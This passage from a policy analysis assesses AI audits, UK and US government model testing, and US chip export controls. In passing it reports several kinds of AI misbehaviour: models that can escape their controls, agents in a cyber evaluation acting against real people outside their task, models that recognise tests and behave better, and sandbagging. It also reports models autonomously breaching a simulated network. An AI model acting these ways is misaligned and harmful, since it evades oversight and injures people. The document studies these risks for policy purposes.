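Gujarat's plants could also respond to a bad report by polluting less, because ways of cleaning up smoke and waste water already existed. A developer whose model can escape its controls may not know how to fix the problem. An accurate audit would then reduce harm only if the developer limited the model's use or withheld it, which would cost far more than correcting a document.

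The number of companies matters too. The researchers had enough plants, hundreds of them, to measure the reform's effect, and enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful. If ten AI developers shared three competent auditors, each developer would soon know all three, and each auditor would depend heavily on a few clients. Paying auditors from a central fund would still help, because a developer could no longer threaten to take its business elsewhere.

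### Early checks on AI companies

So far, outsiders have examined frontier developers mostly at the companies' invitation. In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, for example, METR found weaknesses in the company's reasoning that readers of the public versions could not have seen. This supports the first part of the causal theory, in which an outsider with access finds a mistake.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion with Redwood Research, another AI safety group, was more demanding. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR used about $400,000 in API credits. OpenAI provided these credits, which pay for the use of a model, for free. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

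METR could do this work because OpenAI cooperated. SB 813 would not prevent a company from declining to help the next investigator. The free credits also made the investigators dependent on the company they were investigating, even if this did not affect their conclusions. An investigator who relies on a model for the analysis may also miss a kind of misbehaviour that the model's family tends to overlook or excuse. An auditor could reduce this risk by repeating part of the analysis with a different developer's model and having people check a sample by hand.

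This was also an investigation of a known event, whereas a yearly auditor has to decide where to look without knowing whether anything went wrong.

A separate outside review of OpenAI's internal monitoring found gaps, and the company later widened that monitoring. This change is a behaviour indicator, and testing the theory requires many more of them. It is still unclear how much the review contributed to the improvement, because the summer's incidents had already given OpenAI strong reasons to watch its models more closely. These cases also cannot show whether the prospect of an audit improves conduct beforehand. Developers would have to expect audits they could not refuse, which will not happen before 2028.

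### Cost, secrecy and false assurance

Expense is probably the easiest objection to answer. The $400,000 in credits equals 0.08% of annual revenue for the smallest company that Illinois will cover, though it excludes the investigators' time. As an invented example, if a full audit cost $5 million and ten developers each needed one every year, the audits would break even if they cut the annual probability of a $10 billion disaster by 0.5 percentage points, or of a $100 billion disaster by 0.05 points. Audits could also take up the time of a developer's safety staff, which is harder to replace than money. California's law is meant to limit this by letting one audit satisfy several similar requirements where practicable.

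Confidentiality is a harder problem, because an auditor with wide access sees trade secrets and details of security measures, and a thief could target the auditor instead of the developer. Illinois lets developers keep the work on their own premises and redact the published report. Both precautions are reasonable, but an auditor who can't take notes may struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes, and a backchecker would have little to check. The company also decides what to redact. It must describe and justify each redaction where it can do so safely, but nobody outside the company has an automatic right to check whether the justification is true. Letting a few security-cleared state officials read the full report would largely solve this problem without publishing any secrets.

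Auditors will be scarce at first, because people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them can usually earn more by building them. Many auditors will have worked for the developers they examine, or will hope to. A legal requirement should attract more people into the field, much as mandatory financial audits support a large accounting profession, but training them takes years. If Illinois's deadline arrives before there are enough good auditors, developers will meet the requirement by hiring weak ones.

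The most serious objection is that a bad audit can be worse than none. Suppose that one developer in five is seriously violating its framework, and that auditors never accuse an innocent company. If auditors catch 80% of violations, a clean report lowers the chance that a developer is in violation from 20% to about 5%. If they catch only 20%, the chance is still about 17%. Investors, customers and legislators might relax after either report, because both look the same from outside. Under the old system in Gujarat, auditors wrote thousands of pages of reassuring reports about plants that mostly exceeded pollution limits.

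Defenders of audits can answer that the public already relies on companies' own assurances, and that even a mediocre auditor adds some information. This is true as long as people treat a clean report as weak evidence until auditors have shown that they can find faults. States could test that ability by giving auditors records with planted errors, or by having a second team repeat a random sample of their checks. Without such tests, it would be a warning sign if auditors kept issuing clean reports on companies where journalists, whistleblowers or rival researchers kept finding violations.

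## Government testing of models in the United Kingdom and the United States

Unlike Illinois's auditors, who will depend on the developers that pay them, government testers get their funding from taxpayers, so a developer that dislikes their results can't cut their budget. But they have mostly needed the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, and the developer can always give them less time with the next model or a less revealing version of it.

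The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models for the British government. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025, which AISI describes as a move to a "more focused remit". Its mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems. AISI began without any legal power to demand access to a model, so it has relied on agreements such as the one four developers made at Bletchley Park.

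The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It too started as an AI Safety Institute, and signed voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and described it as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. The department also asked CAISI to assess foreign models and to guard against foreign regulation that would burden American companies.

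Voluntary agreements of this kind don't let the testers block a release, and unlike the European Commission, the testers can't insist on access. Their work could reduce harm by two routes, which can be called find-and-fix and early warning:

test → fault found → developer fixes it → lower hazard → less harm

test → officials learn what models can do → timely decision → less harm

AISI's mission statement describes early warning. The UK government (2025) also claimed that the institute was already helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems came into wide use.

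### Faults that developers fixed

The best-documented cases come from the companies. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An intruder who combined the flaws with another kind of attack could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. It also said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, some of which led to engineering fixes, changes in enforcement or retrained classifiers. Anthropic reported the same month that it had restructured a safeguard, instead of just patching it, because of one flaw that government testers found.

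Here an official reported a specific flaw and the developer made a specific change, a more direct result than any the Seoul commitments have produced. But ChatGPT Agent was already on sale when CAISI found its flaws, so that fix came later than it should have under the theory. Companies also choose which cases to publicise, and one that ignored a report would be unlikely to write about it.

AISI has also measured how hard it is to defeat safeguards. For its first trends report, in December 2025, its experts timed how long they needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works on many harmful requests. Between two models released six months apart, the time rose from minutes to several hours, an estimated 40-fold increase. Every model the institute had tested was still vulnerable to jailbreaks, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still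 vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

A safeguard that holds for several hours will stop merely curious people, but probably not a determined group with weeks to work on it. Once somebody has found a jailbreak, others can copy it in seconds until the developer notices. The number of hours experts need to break a safeguard is therefore a better measure of the developer's work than of the public's safety.

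OpenAI reports a similar improvement for hacking. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent and had an 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times against Astra would still have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. The protection therefore depends heavily on whether OpenAI notices people who keep trying.

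### Who made the safeguards stronger

Company policy probably explains part of the improvement. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards, in force since May 2025, cover biological misuse, the area where AISI found the 40-fold increase. Karnofsky credits the company's policy with getting those safeguards built.

Competition is a less convincing explanation for this safeguard, because few customers choose a model because it refuses to help with biological weapons. Business customers do want agents that outsiders can't hijack, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix the flaws that CAISI found.

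OpenAI attributes Astra's robustness to new training techniques, and says offline tests and jailbreak testing by its own staff and outsiders showed the improvement. It also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer work, which is sensible but makes AISI's measure harder to interpret. If a developer has fixed everything AISI's experts found last time, its model may hold out longer against those experts without being equally robust against new attackers. But the experts have presumably become more skilled, in which case the increase in hours understates the improvement.

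Comparing AISI's list of flaws with the developer's would show more clearly what AISI adds. Suppose a developer finds 20 flaws before release, and AISI, working separately, finds 10, of which 5 are already on the developer's list. AISI has added 5. The developer found half of the flaws AISI found, so it may have found about half of all flaws. That would put the total at about 40, with about 15 still undiscovered. The true total is higher if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws. AISI and the developers could publish these counts without describing any attacks.

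Fixing a fault in one company's model also does little good if attackers can use another. AISI found in 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring, were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking. A later comparison found a smaller gap, though AISI cautioned that it did not show whether open models would match the most recent jumps in capability. On those figures, a stronger safeguard on a closed model delays attackers by months, and its value depends on how defenders use that time.

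### A network with no planted way in

On 1 December 2026, AISI published an early warning titled *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. It reports how three OpenAI models performed on the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated network that a model must break into without human help.

The range, Zero Energy, simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design. AISI had built a weak path into its earlier ranges for models to find. Zero Energy tests whether a model can find a path that nobody deliberately created, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing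 of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% under the same conditions. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

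Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the network had automated defences but no security team watching it. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so they began roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. However, they had no login details or internet access, and the network offered fewer ways in because it was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems. The next version of the range will test an outside attacker and one with a foothold separately.

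No model had completed an older AISI range, The Last Ones, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in April. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. The Decoder says the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 then completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, might have solved Zero Energy with more time or different prompting. AISI can't quantify how much harder the new range is, so these results show that ability rose rapidly but not by how much.

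AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. Two models now solve it every time, so a stronger model can beat them only by being faster or cheaper. If a range takes five months to build and models solve it on first use, officials get one warning from it and then wait for the next range.

### What the result changed

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI launched it on 17 November. OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk hacking help and extra vetting for anyone who wanted broader access. These safeguards came after the test, but that doesn't show that the test caused them.

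OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to be careful, because it had said before releasing GPT-6 Astra that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level in its framework. A model can reach that level by, for example, devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. AISI says its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models. AISI's test is a useful check on a company's judgement of its own product, but it did not change the rating or the safeguards if OpenAI would have chosen the same ones anyway.

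The government's visible response was advice. The same day, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that AI progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency wanted IT teams to expose less to the internet and patch flaws within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

The NCSC had been giving similar warnings for months. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that its chief executive spoke on 3 November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, had said that AI would transform hacking within months. AISI's result gave officials a vivid example to support the warnings they were already giving, and it may have persuaded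 some company directors who had ignored them. One way to check is to compare how quickly organisations patched known flaws before and after 1 December.

AISI's work may have had more influence on the earlier decision to try out frontier models in the government's own cyber defence. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes this trial and cites AISI's evaluations in explaining why these models matter. The citation is the kind of evidence used in contribution analysis, although officials could have learned much the same from the developers.

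CAISI has tested foreign models to give early warning of their risks. In September 2025 it reported that agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were, on average, 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. CAISI didn't need an agreement with DeepSeek, because anyone can download its models, but DeepSeek had no obligation to fix the problems CAISI found. Officials and buyers could still use the report to avoid a risky product. Because CAISI exists partly to promote American AI, it would be useful for another country's laboratory to repeat the comparison.

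### How far a test is from harm

The attacks organisations are reporting don't look much like Zero Energy. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access. They exploited familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said their tools gave them no new capability. So this outcome indicator is getting worse for reasons that AISI's hardest range doesn't measure. Zero Energy is a warning about what attackers might do later if they get an equally capable model without its safeguards.

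Measuring uplift brings a test closer to harm. Uplift is how much a model helps a person compared with the tools they already have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that it should be a core measure of AI safety. They recommend testing people with ordinary tools such as web search, people with the model, and the model alone. The last condition shows whether people are contributing anything or just passing on the model's answer. Their main measure is:

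U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

If 5% of people complete a task with ordinary tools and 10% do so with the model, U is 2. If nobody can complete it without the model and some can with it, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny. But the ratio doesn't measure how many people succeed. U is 5 both when a model raises the success rate from 0.01% to 0.05% and when it raises the rate from 10% to 50%, although the larger rise would produce a thousand times as many additional successes.

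Vaccaro and colleagues found that existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had too few participants, lacked control groups or used incompatible methods. They want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be worrying, and give a fivefold increase in the success rate as an example. If 5% of people succeed unaided, detecting a fivefold increase takes about 80 people in each group. A study of that size would usually fail to detect a doubling of the success rate, which could matter a great deal if thousands of people were trying.

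Researchers also can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they need a harmless task that predicts success at the dangerous one. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest requiring the harmless task to explain at least a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That could leave up to three-quarters unexplained, which is a lot of uncertainty for a decision about catastrophic risk.

In AISI's December 2025 trends report, non-experts with AI models were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recreating a virus as non-experts with only the internet. Somebody would still have to carry out the protocol in a laboratory, and Anthropic's wet-lab trial of that step gave ambiguous results. Hacking requires less human work, since the Astra models carried out the whole attack on Zero Energy by themselves. An unskilled person who had either model without safeguards would therefore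 gain most of its ability. The remaining obstacles would be a real company's defenders and whatever the attacker had to do after getting in.

### Tests that models recognise

AI models often recognise when they are being tested. If they behave better as a result, the test understates how often they would misbehave in ordinary use, and it can show progress that hasn't happened. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of cases they believe are real and never in those they recognise as tests. If the older model recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 90%, testers will record misbehaviour rates of 8% and 1%, even though both models misbehave equally often in ordinary use.

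Vaccaro and colleagues warn that a model can "sandbag", or deliberately underperform, on tests of ability, so a failure may not show that it lacks the ability. Success is stronger evidence, because a model that broke into Zero Energy was able to do so whether or not it knew that the company was invented. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". A model's awareness that it is being tested therefore undermines reassuring results the most, and developers need those results to argue that a model is safe to release.

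### Judging the testers

Testing can also cause harm. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, outside their assigned task. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, tightening controls on internet access, monitoring evaluations in real time and reassessing their design. It resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October. AISI had given the agents internet access because real attackers have it, so tighter controls make the tests safer but less realistic.

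The British government published three objectives for the institute in 2023: to evaluate advanced models, do basic research on AI safety, and help governments, companies and researchers exchange information. An institute could do all three without reducing harm. AISI's review of its work in 2025 lists ten achievements, and the government has said that the institute's testing team is the largest of any government-backed AI body. These are mostly activity indicators, and the organisations reporting them have an interest in the institute's success.

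AISI has put its funding at £66 million a year. CAISI has had far less, and Congress set aside only up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. AISI would break even if it cut the annual probability of a £100 billion disaster by 0.066 percentage points, but no auditor could confirm a cut that small. Auditors could check how many of the flaws each institute reported were new to the developer, how many the developer fixed before release, and which government decisions relied on a test result. Much of that information is in the correspondence between the institutes and the companies.

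## United States export controls on AI chips

Tests and audits are meant to make a model safer once a developer is building it. American export controls on AI chips are meant to delay a rival country that wants to build the most capable models at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has applied them to China since October 2022. Their causal theory runs:

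fewer advanced chips → less computing power in China → slower military and frontier AI → less harm

### The theory in the government's words

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) describes China's military using advanced computing to make decisions faster and run autonomous systems, and its weapons designers using it to improve calculations for nuclear arms and missiles. It also cites the use of AI to surveil citizens. BIS wanted to limit China's ability "to obtain advanced computing chips or further develop AI and 'supercomputer' capabilities" for these purposes. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment, since China could otherwise make its own chips to replace the imports.

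Older controls mostly applied when a seller knew that a product was going to a forbidden use. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and military industry, made it too hard to know how a product would be used. It therefore required a licence for any sale to China of chips above a set performance level, and its default was to refuse most applications. This is a sensible response to a lack of information, but it means slowing all of Chinese AI, most of it civilian, because nobody can identify the military part.

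### From denial to staying ahead

*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) revised the controls. By then, Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, had been selling China the H800, a chip it had built to stay just inside the 2022 limits. The revision blocked those sales.

In its last week, the Biden administration tried to extend licensing to most of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion rule, added a concern from the AI safety debate, that capable models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. It also controlled the weights of some advanced models. The rule had a commercial aim too. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that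 "the world's AI runs on American rails".

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) began letting officials approve exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. Its stated objective is to maintain American "technological superiority". Several conditions protect American buyers from shortages, and the bureau says the conditions are also meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

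In 2022 the controls aimed to keep China's military from gaining certain abilities. The 2026 aim is relative, so the United States could achieve it even if Chinese military AI improved every year. An evaluator has to decide which aim to test.

Policy tightened again in November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote a rule to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power abroad.

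### The rules in December 2026

| Subject | Position |
|---|---|
| Chips more powerful than the H200 class, to China | BIS presumes refusal |
| H200-class and weaker chips, shipped from the United States to China or Macau | Case-by-case review; shipments of a product may not exceed 50% of its US shipments; an independent American laboratory tests samples |
| Chips for Chinese-headquartered firms in other countries | Licence required; BIS presumes refusal |
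| Data centres anywhere that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-headquartered firms | Licence required for the chips since 19 November 2026; existing services have 90 days to obtain one |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Licence required because of the risk of diversion, with an exclusion for qualifying American companies |
| AI Diffusion rule | Mostly rescinded, including the control on model weights |
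| Rule extending controls to affiliates of blacklisted firms | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the November changes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms in its May guidance that the licence requirement applies to Chinese companies abroad. The last line of the table comes from the Bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

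### What the government analysed first

The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* identifies Executive Order 12866 as the main American requirement for cost-benefit analysis. The order exempts rules about military and foreign affairs, but not rules on exporting non-defence goods, which include commercial AI chips. BIS is therefore not exempt from weighing costs and benefits just because a chip rule concerns national security.

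Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can adopt a rule without first proposing it and inviting comments. BIS also need not analyse the rule's effects on small businesses, because that duty applies only to rules that must first be proposed.

BIS has used this freedom from the start. *Export Controls* (2024), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that BIS put the 2022 and 2023 rules into force before the comment period ended, partly to prevent stockpiling. That is a good reason to skip advance consultation, because a year's notice would have let Chinese companies buy years' worth of chips. But it is not a reason to skip estimating a rule's effects, since officials can do that in private and publish the estimate on the day the rule takes effect.

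BIS classified the H200 rule as significant under the executive order and exempted it from a separate deregulation order because its main benefit was to national security, but it quantified only paperwork costs. It expected 100 more licence applications a year, taking 28.3 hours in total, although its own figure of 29.7 minutes per application would give nearly 50 hours. It did not estimate how much computing power China would gain, how many months that might save a Chinese developer, or what harm could follow.

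The AI Diffusion rule had a far wider reach. Its opening describes the risks and benefits of advanced models without figures. Companies could comment until 15 May 2025, the day most of them had to start complying. BIS abandoned the rule through a press release two days earlier. In May 2026, GAO concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule under the law that requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) inferred that the AI Diffusion rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally rescinded most of it six months later. Nobody enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of whether it would have worked.

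Other security rules have had more analysis. According to GAO, BIS assessed the costs and benefits of its rule on foreign technology in connected vehicles, and the Justice Department carried out a full regulatory impact analysis for its rule on foreign access to sensitive personal data.

In May 2025 Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in one quarter because BIS had begun to require licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. If the loss continued at that rate for a year, and half of it would have been profit, the control would cost roughly $16 billion a year. To break even against a $1 trillion catastrophe, BIS would have to argue that the control cuts the annual probability by 1.6 percentage points. Someone who expects AI to decide the military balance between two nuclear powers might accept that, but the control needs a much stronger causal case than a disclosure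 law does.

### From chips to months

The step from fewer chips to slower AI is the easiest to express in numbers. Suppose the computing power used for the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year, and the leader has R times as much as the rival. The rival is then using as much as the leader used this many months ago:

delay = 12 × ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

If frontier training compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every 6 months, so a rival limited to half the leader's compute is 6 months behind, and one limited to a tenth is about 20 months behind.

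If the leader's compute grows at a steady rate, a rival with a constant fraction of that compute stays the same number of months behind. The delay grows if the rival's compute grows more slowly than the leader's. If the rival's compute only doubled each year while the leader's quadrupled, the rival would fall another six months behind annually. The delay also depends on how fast the leader's compute grows. If that growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 40 months behind instead of 20.

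All this assumes that the two sides are alike in everything except chips, and in four respects they may not be.

Algorithmic progress matters most. Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months, which is nearly a threefold improvement each year. When the improvements spread to everyone, the rival needs less compute to match the leader's present ability, so it gets there sooner. In the formula, g becomes about 4 × 3 = 12.

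| Leader's compute relative to rival's | Delay with fixed algorithms | Delay if shared algorithms improve threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5 times | 14 months | 8 months |
| 10 times | 20 months | 11 months |
| 20 times | 26 months | 14 months |

The last column shows how long it takes to match what the leader can do today, while the leader keeps improving. The delay would be longer if American developers kept their best methods secret, and shorter if a shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers to find better methods first.

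A rival can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation that chip controls do not prevent. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports export controls, so it has an interest in the claim being believed. Distillation makes it cheaper to catch up with a stronger model but helps much less with overtaking it.

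For years, a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent the use of the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia. This was legal because BIS had taken the view in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The November rule partly closes that gap. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of the chips' combined speed. An H200 scores about 15,800, so a data centre can provide roughly 760 of them to Chinese customers before the rule applies. DeepSeek reported that training V3, its December 2024 model, took 2.79 million hours of processor time on H800s, which have about the same raw speed. The same training would take about five months on 760 chips. A company could rent from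 several data centres, but training one large model would probably require networking them to share work, and BIS would then count them together.

Finally, a country with few chips can pool them for one training run. If China has a fifth of America's computing power but devotes twice as large a share of it to one run as America does, America's advantage on that run falls from 5 times to 2.5 times. With algorithms held fixed, the delay falls from 14 months to 8. While the chips are pooled, they can't serve customers or run experiments.

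### How many chips, and how many months

Smuggling is the hardest step to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They inferred this from incomplete evidence, and the range is so wide that smuggling could be a minor source of China's supply or one of its main ones. Prosecutions reveal only a fraction of the smuggling. In December 2025 the Justice Department described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, which is about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

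Estimates of Chinese production also differ widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, could produce no more than 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, put the figure at about 800,000. Part of the supply came from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies that reached Huawei despite the controls. Huawei's best chip at the time used two dies, so this was enough for about a million chips.

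Chip counts exaggerate China's position because Huawei's Ascend chips are weaker than Nvidia's best chips. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Chris McGuire used Huawei's published plans to compare the total computing power of the two companies' chips. He estimated that Huawei would produce 5% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 2% in 2027, which means Chinese chipmaking could grow quickly and still fall further behind.

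*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) measured installed computing power using a dataset of 500 systems. The United States had about 75% of the dataset's total performance and China 15%. The true shares could be quite different, because the dataset covered only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and Chinese owners have good reason to hide their systems. The dataset also counts machines by location, so chips that Chinese companies rent abroad appear under another country.

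The capability gap between American and Chinese models is better measured. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale and counts how many months Chinese models take to match an American model's score. In January 2026 it put the average since 2023 at 7 months, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 14. In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier. Both figures compare released models, so they leave out any models that the leading American developers haven't released. Benchmarks may also overstate the capability of models trained with those benchmarks in mind.

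A ratio of 75% to 15% is five to one, and the table gives a delay of 8 months for that ratio if algorithms improve and spread. That is close to the measured gap, but it should not be counted as confirmation. National totals are a poor guide to the largest training run in each country, and distillation, renting and pooling could have shortened the delay while something unrelated to chips lengthened it.

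### Two readings of the same gap

Supporters of the controls can point out that Chinese developers have talented engineers, plenty of money and a government that wants them to win, yet have stayed months behind for three years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips, and he had little reason to make American policy look effective. On this view, the models that impressed people in early 2025 are weak evidence that the controls failed, because DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which were legal to sell to China until the 2023 revision. Chips last for years, so a control takes time to affect what a company can train.

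Critics consider the same 7 months a very small gain for several years of lost sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50%. Nvidia benefits from weaker controls, but the argument that the controls failed does not depend on Huang's motives. If scarcity forced Chinese developers to become more efficient and gave Huawei customers it would not otherwise have had, the controls may have strengthened the industry they were supposed to hold back.

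The size of the gap doesn't show which reading is right, because neither side knows how large it would have been without the controls. China might have been 7 months behind anyway, since American companies started ahead and spent more on data centres, or it might have drawn level by 2025. The two readings do lead to different predictions for the years to the end of 2029.

If the controls work, the gap should hold or widen while American computing power keeps growing faster than China's. Chinese companies should also keep complaining of shortages, delaying large models and limiting how much customers can use them. Large sales of H200 chips to China should narrow the gap after perhaps a year. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get more than 20 times as much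 of the AI computing power produced in 2026 as China would. With large H200 exports, the ratio would fall below seven. If algorithms did not change, a lasting drop of that size would shorten the delay from about 26 months to less than 17.

If the controls fail, the gap should shrink towards zero whether or not Washington approves the H200 sales, because a lack of chips never held China back. Chinese buyers should increasingly choose domestic chips even when they can buy American ones. Smuggling should decline as the reason for it disappears, and Huawei should start winning customers in other countries.

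It will be hard to tell these apart. BIS loosened one control in January 2026 and tightened another in November, so their effects could cancel out. The Chinese government has also discouraged its companies from buying some Nvidia chips, and a resulting fall in imports would look much like the effect of an American control. If officials published how many H200s they licensed and how many reached China, researchers could at least distinguish what the United States allowed from what Chinese companies bought.

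### Whether a slower rival means less harm

Even a perfect measurement of the delay in Chinese AI would not show whether the controls reduce the harms they target. The 2022 rule was about nuclear weapons, missiles and surveillance, but the benchmarks behind the 7-month figure mostly cover mathematics, programming and general knowledge. States designed nuclear weapons long before modern AI chips existed, and a camera network that recognises faces does not need a frontier model. China's best language model could therefore be a year behind while its missile designers were barely affected. There is no public estimate of how much the chip controls have delayed any Chinese weapons programme.

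Delay also reduces risk only while it lasts, unless someone uses the time to reduce the risk that follows. Suppose a certain ability would add a 1% chance of catastrophe each year once China had it. A 7-month delay would by itself avoid about 0.6 percentage points of risk, once. Defenders against hacking could use the time to fix flaws, but the time would be much less useful against a military ability with no known defence.

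For AI safety, the most important argument for a lead is that a developer with no close rival can be careful without being overtaken. Anthropic's remaining promise to delay a model depends partly on this argument. But the rivals Anthropic watches most closely are in the United States. OpenAI and Google buy as many chips as they can get, and controls on exports to China do not slow them. A 7-month lead over DeepSeek gives Anthropic little room to pause if OpenAI is two months behind.

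The controls might increase some dangers. A Chinese government that believes it is being shut out of a decisive technology has less reason to share information about accidents or agree to common limits, and more reason to rush. Some analysts also worry that if China depends less on chips made in Taiwan, it would lose less in a war that stopped production there. Others answer that a militarily weaker China would be less likely to start such a war. Nobody can test either claim with the data on chips and benchmarks.

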